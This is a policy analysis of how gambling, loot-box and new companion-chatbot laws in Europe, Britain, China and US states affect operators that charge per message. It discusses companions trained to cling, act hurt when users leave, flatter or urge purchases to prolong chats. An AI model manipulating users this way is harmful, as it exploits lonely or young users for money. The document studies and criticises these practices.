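The trade bodies Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation (EGDF) called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". They warned in a joint statement, quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), that Europeans would have fewer games to choose from and that the act would undermine protections that already work.

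Supercell's chief executive, Ilkka Paananen, says that about 95% of the company's monthly players pay nothing. One argument is that the few who pay support free games for everyone else, so making it harder to pay would mean fewer of them. Free games benefit people who enjoy them and couldn't afford to buy them. But the same figure means that all of Supercell's income from purchases in a given month comes from about one player in 20. Purchase records from other games show that spending among paying players can also be very uneven. The fact that most players spend little or nothing doesn't show whether the heaviest spenders need protection.

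The industry also argues that parents should decide. Ukie objects to blanket restrictions because they take the choice away from parents, who know their own children. Germany's trade association complains that the draft applies the same bans to children of 6 and 17. That criticism is reasonable, since a 17-year-old with a job is in a very different position. But parents have to understand what they are choosing, and the British research found that a third of them don't, even though the controls exist. Better information might fix this, and the British plan will test whether it does.

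Companies have a stronger argument about vague definitions. King's president, Todd Green, said companies would struggle to tell whether ordinary optional purchases or ways of progressing through a game were covered. Petrov points out that the draft doesn't explain how a game with both adult and teenage players should handle purchases needed to progress, or whether switching off a currency would stop a child from spending coins they already had. Large companies can pay lawyers to interpret the rules, but small studios may avoid anything that looks risky. Park and colleagues describe a similar problem with a former Korean law that kept children under 16 out of online games overnight. Small developers struggled to afford the age checks it required.

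Paananen also objects to showing prices in euros. Players buy currency at different prices through bundles and offers, so he calls any figure "a guess". He has a point, since in the example of the three-coin reply the app would show 6 cents when the user had paid 5. But a guess that is wrong by a cent is still more useful to someone watching their budget than a price in coins. In *Life inside a video game*, Lo and Mora (2026) make the consumer groups' case that spending is hard to track because the currencies are confusing. Companies could also avoid the problem by selling things directly for money.

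EGDF's *Commission’s Consumer Protection Plans Threaten the Games Industry* raises the most interesting objection for companion apps. Developers have long treated in-game currency as content that players use within a game, but European authorities want to treat it as a digital representation of value. EGDF argues that every use of the currency would then be a separate purchase and contract, which players would have to approve in a pop-up window.

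A pop-up before each purchase might be tolerable in a game where people buy something once an hour, but an app that charges by the message could have to show one before every line of conversation. Users would notice what they were spending, but few would tolerate the interruptions, so the operator would have a strong reason to switch to a subscription. A rule about currency could therefore change how companion apps make money more than any rule about loot boxes would. However, EGDF has an interest in describing the worst case, and lawmakers could let people approve a small budget in advance.

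### What replaced the banned designs

Few of these rules clearly changed what sellers earned money from. Japan's did, but only for complete gacha, and companies kept earning money from random draws. Belgium's ban did too, but only for companies that obeyed it. Nexon stopped selling cubes for cash after a fine, a public scandal and years of pressure from players, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

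Some companies removed paid loot boxes without being forced to. Meschik and colleagues mention *Brawl Stars* and *Overwatch 2*, and suggest that growing public and legal attention may partly explain such decisions. They add that both games still have other dark patterns. One common alternative is the battle pass, which players buy once for a season and which gives them items as they play. Its price is fixed and its items aren't random, so it limits what a player can spend on it. But players get full value only if they play enough before the season ends, which puts pressure on them to play more instead of spending more.

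In 2019, Valve changed *Counter-Strike* in France so that players see what is in a container before they pay to open it. They have to buy that item before they can see what the next container holds. Players no longer pay for an unknown item, but the next item is still left to chance, and some may buy an item they don't want in order to see it.

The odds rules and age ratings mostly changed what companies disclosed. Chinese companies published their odds but seldom put them where buyers would see them, and *EA Sports FC* got a higher rating but still sells packs. But disclosure can lead to larger changes later. Regulators and players can catch a company lying about odds it has published, and the proposed European act could restrict what a game may sell based on a PEGI rating of 16.

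Sellers tended to change whatever feature the rule named and keep as much of the income as they could. Companion operators would probably respond the same way to a law against charging per message. They could charge by the scene or by the minute, or sell "energy" that conversation uses up, as Rolet AI already does. They would still earn more when a user kept talking. To remove that incentive, lawmakers would have to limit any charge that rises with use. Even then, advertising would still create a similar incentive.

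## Before-and-after studies of limits on spending and use

Gambling regulators have generally gone further than games regulators in limiting what a company can earn from its heaviest customers, and some have published figures from before and after the limits took effect. Such rules can require companies to show customers what they are spending, limit how much customers may spend or play, or reduce what the seller earns from each additional purchase. For an app that charges by the message, a price notice would leave the margin of *p* − *c* unchanged, a monthly limit would cap the number of messages *m* the operator can sell to one person, and a maximum price would lower *p*. If companies encourage heavy use because it is profitable, rules that make it less profitable should have the largest effect.

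### Telling customers what they spend

Companies sold conversation by the minute long before companion AI. Americans in the 1980s and 1990s reached chat lines through "900 numbers", and the charges appeared on their phone bills. The Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act of 1992 and the FTC rule that followed it required any call costing more than $2 to begin with a free announcement of the price, so callers could hang up before paying. The law also stopped phone companies from disconnecting people's ordinary service over unpaid 900 charges, so a chat line could be less sure of collecting a $500 bill from a lonely caller.

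Some British services sold chat by text and charged for each message, which is very close to per-message pricing for companion apps. The regulator's code of practice required them to tell users each time they had spent another £10, and to end the service if the user didn't respond. Such a notice mostly reaches heavy spenders, whereas an announcement at the start of a call reaches every caller once, however much they spend. In the invented companion app, where a message costs 2 cents, a notice after every $10 would reach a light user once in five months and a heavy user six times a month.

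These rules set out what sellers had to do, but finding out whether heavy callers spent less would take billing records from before and after the rules.

Dating sites have also charged people to talk to members who didn't exist. On Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, men bought credits to contact women. In 2016, its owner agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle charges by the FTC and several states that it had used fake female profiles to attract paying members and had failed to protect users' data. In 2014, JDI Dating agreed to pay $616,165 over computer-generated messages that seemed to come from other members. Users had to buy a membership to reply.

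Both settlements concerned deception rather than the sale of conversation. A companion operator that tells users its characters are artificial avoids this deception and can still charge for every message.

Research for Britain's Gambling Commission suggests one reason why notices may have little effect. *Gambling Commission Research Says Available Information Is Not Informed Choice* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the regulator asked players what an informed choice meant to them and found that they could have information available without feeling informed. Loot box odds shown only on another page have the same weakness.

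### China's limits for minors

In November 2019, China limited players under 18 to 1.5 hours of online games a day, or three on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. It also capped their spending at 200 yuan a month (about $28) for ages 8 to 15 and 400 yuan for ages 16 and 17. In September 2021, it cut playing time to one hour an evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

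Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the time limit in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, using data on 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion accounts. The data came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, and covered the 11 weeks before and after the 2019 rule began. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The average weekly share of accounts that played heavily rose from 0.77% before the rule to 0.88% after it, and from 0.44% to 0.59% around the 2021 change.

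The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that the 2019 rule was ineffective. They suggest that children may have used adults' accounts or that small companies may have ignored the rule. They don't believe it backfired, because the rise in heavy play was well below the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful change, and heavy play rose more in several countries without the rule, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden.

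But the study could easily have missed a real fall among minors, because the data didn't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2020. Suppose minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in the Unity data. If all of them had stopped playing heavily, the overall rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, a change much smaller than the normal variation from week to week.

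Unity's data also come mainly from smaller companies' games. Tencent reported a large fall in minors' playing time and spending after the 2021 rule. In September 2021, minors accounted for 0.7% of playing time, down from 6.4% a year earlier, and 1.1% of spending, down from 4.8%. These figures may overstate the fall, because Tencent had an interest in showing the government that it had complied, and a child using a parent's account would count as an adult. Some of the fall is probably real, since identity checks let a company lock out children who use their own accounts. Tencent also lost little revenue by complying, because minors had provided less than 5% of it.

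### Norway's machines and loss limits

Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in 2001, many of them in shopping centers, grocery stores and bus stations. In July 2006, it stopped them from accepting banknotes, and a year later it removed them altogether. The state-owned company Norsk Tipping began installing replacements in 2009. There were about a fifth as many, and players had to use a personal card, which let the company cap their losses.

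*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) combined telephone surveys of about 28,000 people. The table gives its estimates of the share of Norwegians who had taken part in each activity in the previous year.

| Activity | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
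| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino-style games, not poker | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

After the ban, machine play fell by 17 percentage points, while use of foreign websites rose by less than one. Some players switched to other kinds of gambling, but far fewer than had used the machines. The figures measure how many people gambled, not how much they lost, so a small group could have moved large sums abroad. Engebø works for the Norwegian gambling regulator. Few people answered the surveys (10% of those the pollsters tried to reach in 2010, and 4% in 2020), but polling errors are unlikely to account for a fall of more than 90%.

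This case also can't show how well loss limits work by themselves, because Norway had removed the old machines before it introduced the new ones. *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines* reviews similar policies elsewhere and reports that larger reductions work better. It also reports that in many of the places studied, cuts in gambling at physical venues did not lead to more online gambling.

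Norsk Tipping began offering online casino-style games in 2014, with mandatory loss limits. Use of foreign websites stayed fairly stable, but the share of Norwegians playing such games online more than tripled. A legal product with limits may have kept some people away from foreign sites while attracting others who wouldn't otherwise have played.

In 2016, Norsk Tipping introduced a single mandatory limit on losses across all its games. Players choose their own limit, up to 20,000 kroner a month (about €1,700), according to Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit for customers*. In June 2023, the maximum for players under 20 fell to 2,000 kroner a month. About 2,000 of the company's 30,000 players in that age group (about 7%) had lost more than this in at least one month of the previous year. Since February 2025, the maximum has been 3,000 kroner a month for players aged 20 and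 21 and 5,000 kroner for those aged 22 to 24 (Norsk Tipping, 2025).

In the presentation *Experience with global mandatory loss limits*, Norsk Tipping credits the limit with preventing problem gambling. The independent evidence is less clear. Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says* describes a 2022 university survey answered by about 7,400 of the 30,000 people invited. The Norwegian government's *Handlingsplan mot speleproblem 2026–2029*, an action plan on gambling problems, confirms a statistically significant fall in problem gambling between 2019 and 2022. The limit had been in force for three years by 2019, and the pandemic came in between, so the fall may have had other causes. The plan adds that Norsk Tipping's later figures show some increase in problem gambling, especially among young men.

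There is little sign that the limits have recently been pushing Norwegians to foreign gambling companies. Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling* reports that 2.6% of Norwegian gamblers used unlicensed foreign companies in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2024. The figures, which the regulator uses to defend the state monopoly, don't show how much those gamblers spent.

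A limit has little effect if it is too high for most people to reach. The sports betting company bwin limited how much customers could deposit. Broda, LaPlante and colleagues followed 47,000 of its customers for two years in *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (2008) and found that only 160, or 0.3%, ever exceeded the limits. Those customers' betting became slightly riskier afterward. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people set their own time limits and used their apps less.

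### Cutting the stake on betting-shop machines

Until April 2019, people could bet up to £100 at a time on category B2 gambling machines in British betting shops. The government then cut the maximum to £2. If a machine keeps an average of 3% of each bet, a £100 bet earns the shop £3 and a £2 bet earns it 6 pence, so a customer has to bet 50 times to bring in what one £100 bet did. Besides limiting how much customers could bet at a time, the rule removed almost all the shop's income from each further bet by the heaviest players.

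The Gambling Commission measures revenue as gross gambling yield, the money customers stake minus the winnings they get back. Its *Industry Statistics* (2020) compares the year after the change with the year before. Some of the categories below overlap because B2 and B3 machines are also found outside betting shops.

| Source of revenue | Change in a year | Revenue in 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| B2 machines | −99.0% | £12 million |
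| B3 machines, which already had a £2 limit | +39.5% | £1.5 billion |
| All machines in betting shops | −41.2% | about £1.1 billion |
| Online betting, bingo and casino games | +8.1% | £5.7 billion |
| All gambling, including lotteries | −0.6% | £14.2 billion |

Revenue from B2 machines fell by about £1.2 billion, while revenue from B3 machines rose by £435 million, more than a third of the amount lost. Many players therefore probably moved to B3 machines, but betting shops' machine revenue still fell by £752 million. The government had expected the measure to cost businesses £540 million a year, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews such estimates. The number of betting shops fell by 7.7% over the year.

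Online gambling revenue rose by £426 million, which would have replaced a little over half of the betting shops' loss if it had all come from people who used to play the machines. Some of it almost certainly didn't, since online gambling was already growing. The National Lottery grew too, which helps explain why total gambling revenue hardly fell. These are industry totals, so we can't tell from them where any particular customer's money went.

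The pandemic closed betting shops for only the last 11 days of the year, or 3% of the period. An earlier edition of the Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020) covers October 2018 to September 2019, before the closures. Only half of that period came after the stake cut, and B2 revenue fell by 46.4%, about what one would expect if the revenue had almost disappeared as soon as the rule took effect.

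### A stake limit that left revenue growing

Britain limited stakes on online slots in 2025, to £5 for adults from April 9 and to £2 for those aged 18 to 24 from May 21. This time, revenue kept growing. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026), which covers the largest online operators, reports that slots revenue in January to March 2026 was £773 million, up 12% from the same months of 2025. Spins rose by 7% and active accounts by 6%. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that online casino revenue across the industry rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the 2025–26 financial year.

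Several operators changed how they measured sessions during the year, which makes some of the more encouraging figures hard to interpret. Revenue per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, and the share of sessions lasting over an hour fell from 5.9% to 4.4%. If operators started counting one long visit as two short ones, both figures would fall even if players behaved as before.

Revenue per spin, which doesn't depend on how operators define a session, rose by about 5%, from 2.9 to 3.1 pence. Revenue per active account rose by about 6%, from roughly £51 to £54 a month. If operators earned less from their heaviest customers because of the limit, they made up for it elsewhere.

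Earlier data may explain why the limit had so little visible effect. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* reports that only 3.3% of spins in late 2021 and early 2022 had stakes above £2, and 0.1% had stakes above £10. A £5 limit would therefore have affected very few spins. Large bets account for a bigger share of the money staked than of the spins. If 1% of spins were at £10 and the rest at £1, the £10 spins would make up about 9% of the money staked. But cutting them to £5 would reduce the total by less than 5%, which a year of ordinary growth could easily offset.

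Without a comparison group, no one can tell from these totals how much operators would have earned with no limit. The National Centre for Social Research is studying the limits along with other gambling reforms, using surveys, interviews and operators' data. It expects to report by the end of 2026 (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Evaluation update*).

The Gambling Commission assessed rules on game design that took effect in October 2021. They included a ban on autoplay and a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin, which limits how quickly an operator can earn money from one player. In the following six months, the share of accounts that lost over £1,000 in a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%. The share of sessions lasting over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, but the number of such sessions rose by about 6% because people played more sessions overall.

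### Taking loot boxes out of a game

On March 24, 2019, Blizzard stopped selling loot boxes in *Heroes of the Storm*, a free online team game. Players could still earn them by playing and buy particular costumes and other decorations directly. The change ended Blizzard's income from selling random draws in the game, but didn't limit what anyone could spend.

Zendle surveyed players just before the change and again about two months later. The 112 people in the final sample reported how much they had spent on the game in the past month. In the first survey, they also answered a standard questionnaire about gambling problems.

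| Severity of gambling problems | Players | Average monthly spending before | Average monthly spending after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | $8.47 | $8.47 |
| Low risk | 29 | $11.37 | $6.58 |
| Moderate risk | 9 | $21.11 | $38.88 |
| Problem gambling | 15 | $83.86 | $48.46 |

Problem gamblers spent 42% less after the change, while people without gambling problems spent the same. The 15 problem gamblers provided 55% of all the players' spending before the change and 41% after it, based on multiplying each average by the number of players. Total spending fell by about 22%. This suggests that loot boxes had been bringing in extra money from problem gamblers that they didn't just spend on costumes instead.

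After a correction for testing four groups at once, the fall among problem gamblers was no longer statistically significant in the standard test, but it was significant in a second test that is less sensitive to extreme values. Zendle asked for a new study, with its methods registered in advance, to check the result.

The sample also lost many problem gamblers, the group that mattered most. Zendle excluded 91 people from the first survey because they reported spending more in one session than in the whole month, which is impossible. Fifty-eight of them were problem gamblers, compared with 15 in the final sample. When Zendle repeated the analysis with the impossible answers included, problem gamblers still spent less after the change, but so did people at low risk.

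People who were spending $84 a month in March might have spent less by May anyway, because heavy spending in apps often comes in bursts, as Kooti and colleagues found. A similar game that kept its loot boxes would have been a useful comparison. The survey also asked about only one game, so problem gamblers may have bought loot boxes in another.

### Rules on schemes for high spenders

Gambling companies often enroll their most valuable customers in VIP schemes, which offer rewards such as bonuses and hospitality. In October 2020, the Gambling Commission tightened its rules on these schemes. Companies now have to check that VIPs can afford what they spend, look for signs of harm, and make a senior executive responsible for the scheme. The rules make it more expensive and riskier to encourage a heavy spender to bet more, without changing what a bet earns.

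The schemes shrank sharply. According to the Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring*, 22 operators had 42,349 customers in their schemes before the change, while the 18 that supplied figures for the period after it had 1,711. By 2023–24, there were 1,616. One operator had accounted for 22,000 of the original members, more than half the total. The median scheme also shrank, from 166 members to about 36, but later grew to 66.

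Much of the fall in membership came before the rules took effect. The Gambling Commission said in 2020 that membership had dropped by 70% since it challenged the industry the previous year to improve. If the total fall was about 90%, as the regulator estimated in a passage quoted by SBC News (2025), then for every 100 original members, about 30 remained after the threat of regulation and about 10 after the rules. The threat may have mattered as much as the rules, but it was credible because the regulator could impose them.

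*The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, which uses data from before the rules, found that the top 1% of British online customers provided 37.4% of revenue and the top 10% provided 79%. In 2023–24, VIPs provided 3% of revenue at the 12 operators that gave the Gambling Commission figures. That 3% covers only members of VIP schemes, so it excludes a customer who has left a scheme but still loses £5,000 a year. The two studies therefore don't show that dependence on heavy spenders fell from 37% to 3%.

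The effects also differed between parts of the industry. At eight online operators, annual revenue from VIPs was £16.5 million in 2021–22, rose the following year, then fell to £10.9 million in 2023–24. At four land-based casinos, it rose from £19.2 million to £52.4 million over the same period, though part of this rise may reflect recovery from the pandemic.

The Gambling Commission found fewer cases of misconduct involving VIP schemes, but it cannot monitor whether the schemes' members suffer harm from gambling. In September 2026, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) still described the industry as "particularly reliant on a small proportion" of heavy spenders. *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the regulator decided that July to phase in these assessments for high-spending online gamblers, whether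 or not a company calls them VIPs.

### Whether lowering the seller's income worked best

The betting-shop stake cut reduced revenue more than any of the other measures, which supports the idea that rules should target what a seller earns from one more purchase. But the online slots limit also capped stakes, and revenue kept growing. The £2 limit on machines was a fiftieth of the old maximum, whereas the £5 limit online affected few spins. How far a rule cuts into heavy customers' spending seems to matter at least as much as the type of rule.

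Strict limits on customers can also have large effects when the company enforces them, as Tencent's figures suggest. They can change the seller's incentives too. Once a Norwegian has lost the monthly maximum, Norsk Tipping gains nothing more that month by encouraging them to play.

The evidence for rules that only inform people is the weakest. That may be because nobody collected the spending records, so the weak evidence doesn't prove that these rules fail.

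The invented companion app shows how such rules would affect an operator's incentive to train a clinging model. Its heavy users each send 3,000 messages a month, or 4,500 with the clinging model. Each message costs the user 2 cents and the operator 0.8 cents. The table assumes that the rules don't change how many messages people want to send.

| Rule | Profit per heavy user, original model | Profit per heavy user, clinging model | Gain from clinging |
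|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a price notice that users ignore | $36 | $54 | +$18 |
| Maximum price of 1 cent a message | $6 | $9 | +$3 |
| $30 monthly limit, after which chat stops | $18 | $18 | $0 |
| $30 monthly limit, after which chat is free | $6 | −$6 | −$12 |

A maximum price per message weakens the operator's incentive to encourage more messages, but doesn't remove it unless the price falls to the cost of computing a reply. Cheaper messages might also lead people to send more of them. A monthly spending limit removes the gain from pressing someone to send more messages if they would reach the limit anyway. If the operator also has to continue the conversation for free after that, it has the same reason as a subscription operator to discourage heavy use.

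The limit would still leave the operator with a reason to get everyone else to spend more. A user who pays $2 a month could pay $28 more before reaching the limit. The operator might do best to make the companion less clingy with its heaviest users and more clingy with the rest. Gambling revenue figures wouldn't reveal this kind of change, so a study of spending limits on companion apps would need to examine how the companions behave as well as what users pay.

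Users could also get around a limit by opening another app. Norway's limit covers all of a player's gambling with Norsk Tipping because the company identifies every customer and has a monopoly on many games. Companion AI has many competing operators, and a $30 limit on each would let someone who uses three apps spend $90.

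## Laws and operator limits aimed at companion AI

Most laws on companion AI protect children by restricting what a companion may write to them or how long they may talk to it. Hardly any affect the price of a message. An operator that charges by the message earns the price minus the computing cost from each further message, so it has an incentive to get users to send more. A law can forbid some ways of doing this without removing the incentive.

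### California's first law and the clause it lost

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

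These laws and limits don't change how much an operator earns from each additional message. A teenager sending two messages a minute at 2 cents each could spend $7.20 before the first reminder appears at three hours. Someone who talked for 75 minutes a day, the average on Character.AI in early 2024, would never see a reminder.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. According to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), the bill at first required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Lawmakers later extended this clause to users of all ages, and the Senate passed the bill with the clause included, 28–5, in June 2025. Amendments on September 4 removed the clause and a requirement for independent audits. California Senate Rules Committee's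 *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for the final vote, says the Assembly's changes "significantly narrow" the bill.

The part about unpredictable rewards addressed a pattern also used in slot machines. The part about engagement was much broader. Chai's continuation label, which counts a reply as good if the user keeps writing, is close to a response rate, so the clause might have stopped an operator from training on it. The operator could still have charged any price per message, but it would have had fewer lawful ways to get people to send more. The wording could also have caught harmless improvements that encourage engagement, such as a companion remembering last week's conversation.

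The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the clause restricted speech. If so, American constitutional law would have required the state to have a compelling reason and to draw the rule narrowly. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting what all users could experience, "especially adults". Trade associations also opposed the bill, and it is unclear from the analysis which objection persuaded the Assembly. A limit on what operators charge might be easier to defend against the free speech argument, because it regulates a sale more than the content of a conversation. An operator could still argue that making conversation harder to sell also restricts speech.

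### State laws against manipulative engagement

By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor had vetoed a chatbot bill and that Hawaii's was awaiting signature. Unlike the final version of SB 243, some of the newer laws regulate how a companion holds a user's attention.

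Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026), Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) and New York's *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) all take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill on October 28. An earlier New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to interrupt long sessions with notices (Flack Broadcasting, 2025). Most of California's second law, SB 1119 (text in CalMatters, 2026), takes effect in July 2027. It is also known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

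The table shows which practices each of these laws restricts when the user is a minor.

| Practice | Oregon | Washington | New York | California's second law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting hurt when the user wants to leave | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an emotional appeal | Partly |
| Heavy praise or flattery | If meant to prolong use or reinforce behavior | If meant to prolong use or build attachment | Yes | Yes |
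| Urging the user to come back often | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asking for purchases to keep the relationship going | No | Yes | If framed as an emotional appeal | Yes |
| More than two hours' use a day | No | No | No | Yes, unless a parent allows it |

Washington and California come closest to regulating per-message pricing because their laws explicitly address spending. Suppose a 15-year-old runs out of coins, and her companion tells her that he will have to leave unless she buys more. Both laws require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent that message. Neither stops the app from showing her an ordinary notice that her balance is empty, with a button to buy more, and the operator still earns the same margin on every message she buys.

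The rules on goodbyes could make some techniques unprofitable. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a companion that acted hurt received about 0.7 more messages than one that gave a neutral farewell. At the invented app's margin of 1.2 cents per message, those extra messages are worth less than a cent. Oregon allows people to sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so an operator would lose money if it had to pay damages for even one in 100,000 such replies.

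But Oregon's clause on goodbyes covers replies that arouse feelings of distress, loneliness, abandonment, guilt or sympathy, while the most effective reply in that experiment used curiosity. A companion that mentions "one more thing" arouses none of the listed feelings, though Washington's ban on statements designed to discourage breaks might cover it. An operator that stopped its companion from pleading but let it go on hinting would comply more easily with Oregon's law and probably keep more customers.

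Oregon also adopts part of the clause that California dropped. Operators must try to prevent companions from giving minors rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", for the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing time spent. The purpose requirement makes an operator's training records important evidence. An operator that trained a reward model to predict whether teenagers keep writing would have trouble denying that purpose, though a court would still have to decide whether an appealing reply counts as a reward.

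The law also has a gap in its definition of a companion. It covers only systems that simulate a relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a personal dialogue. An operator might escape the law by removing only the unprompted questions.

A person suing in Oregon needs to show a loss of money or property or some other injury. Per-message pricing could make this easier, because a user may be able to point to, say, ten messages bought after the companion made them feel guilty for saying goodbye. A subscriber would have paid the same fee either way. The billing records of operators that charge by the message are therefore unusually good evidence against those operators, if users can obtain them.

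New York's law addresses engagement most directly, but narrowly. One of its 12 "unsafe" features is output that optimizes engagement in a way that overrides the companion's safety guardrails. An operator could presumably still optimize for engagement within those guardrails. Other clauses may restrict companions more. For example, one is against emotional questions that go beyond what a minor has asked about, and another is against using personal information the minor shared more than 12 hours earlier.

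Under the law, the attorney general can seek repayment to users, the operator's profits from a violation, and a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Taking back the profits wouldn't deter an operator by itself. If the state recovered them in one case out of ten, the operator would keep them in the other nine, so breaking the law would still be profitable on average. Adding the penalty can make it unprofitable.

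A court can also order an operator to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. For an operator like Chai, whose reward models improved as it collected more conversations, losing those models could cost more than a fine. But it is unclear whether a conversation prolonged by forbidden flattery would count as unlawfully obtained data.

These laws are harder to apply than a price limit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, which compares the three West Coast states, notes that Washington doesn't define "excessive praise" and that its ban on urging users to return could cover a reminder to continue a conversation. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck, an analyst at the forum, similarly asked of New York's law "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".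 That law also covers general assistants, and the state's Business Council argued that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

### California's limits on time and data

SB 1119 will also require operators, by default, to end a minor's session after one hour and limit the day's total to two hours across all the companion chatbots they control. They must also switch off push notifications and, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17, the companion's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

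A two-hour daily limit caps the number of messages an operator can sell, but at two messages a minute, a teenager could still send 7,200 a month and pay $144 at the invented app's prices. Even with the clinging model, the app's heavy users chat for only about 75 minutes a day. If they were minors, they could still send all their messages by taking a break after the first hour, so the limit wouldn't reduce what the operator gains from the clinging model. A time limit might also lead operators to charge more per message.

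SB 1119 influences pricing more through its required risk assessment. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion that minors can use, an operator must assess the harms it could cause them, including reasonably foreseeable financial harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. An operator that let a 14-year-old buy unlimited messages would have to consider the financial harm this could cause her. The operator can choose the remedy, which could be a spending limit or something weaker, such as a warning. Independent auditors will check operators' compliance, but the first audits aren't due until 2029.

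The law's limits on data could affect training more directly. Operators may use personal information from a minor's chats only as necessary to provide or maintain a service the minor requested, or for safety and legal purposes. Training a reward model on those chats to make other users talk longer seems hard to justify under that rule. An operator could argue that improving the model is part of maintaining the service, and a court may have to decide. Advertisers also may not target minors using personal information from their chats, although an operator can show ads related to products a minor mentions during the session. The restriction on targeting could lower *a*, the advertising income per message.

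Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119. The company said the law combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. A time limit costs an operator less when subscribers pay a flat fee, because it also saves computing. This is consistent with OpenAI's support for the law, though the company had other reasons to support child safety laws, including lawsuits over ChatGPT.

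### Congress, China, Europe and Britain

Three bills in Congress, the GUARD, CHAT and SAFE Bots Acts, would regulate chatbots nationally. As first introduced, the GUARD Act would have barred minors from using AI companions, which would have ended operators' income from minors' messages but left their income from adults unchanged. Congress has done little to regulate AI so far, and President Trump has warned states against doing it themselves, so operators face different rules from state to state.

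In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. They required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and prohibited operators from making users' dependence a design goal. The reminder, like California's, would not change the margin per message. The dependence rule concerned operators' goals, so enforcing it could require examining how they choose and train their models.

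The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk, but Eom and colleagues argue that lawmakers had task-based systems in mind and that the framework fits companions poorly. It focuses on harmful decisions, whereas dependence on a companion builds up over weeks or months. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would affect per-message apps more by requiring them to show prices in real money, but their margin per message would stay the same.

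Britain's main law on online harms is the Online Safety Act, which the regulator Ofcom enforces. A chatbot that encourages self-harm may break it. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the act does not make it illegal to design a companion to be manipulative or addictive. In June 2026, the government was considering age limits for chatbots and restrictions on addictive design, and Ofcom was investigating one companion service over its age checks. Such checks affect who can buy messages but not how much the operator earns from them.

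### Investigations and lawsuits

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies with companion-like chatbots, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law. The answers could be more informative than any outside audit, especially if they included the results of live tests. A report showing that an operator kept a companion model because it sold more credits would be direct evidence that pricing influenced its choice.

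Lawsuits have mostly concerned severe harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son took his own life, and the parties have since settled. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws.

Liability for harm can lower what a message earns even if nobody sues over prices. If each additional message slightly raises the chance of a harm that the operator would have to pay for, at an average cost of *l* per message, the operator earns *p* − *c* − *l*. With expected claims of half a cent per message, the invented app's margin would fall from 1.2 cents to 0.7 cents. The same liability would make an extra message even less attractive to a subscription operator. However, liability discourages extra messages only if the risk rises with use. If the danger lies in a few kinds of conversation,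 an operator could avoid those and keep encouraging the rest.

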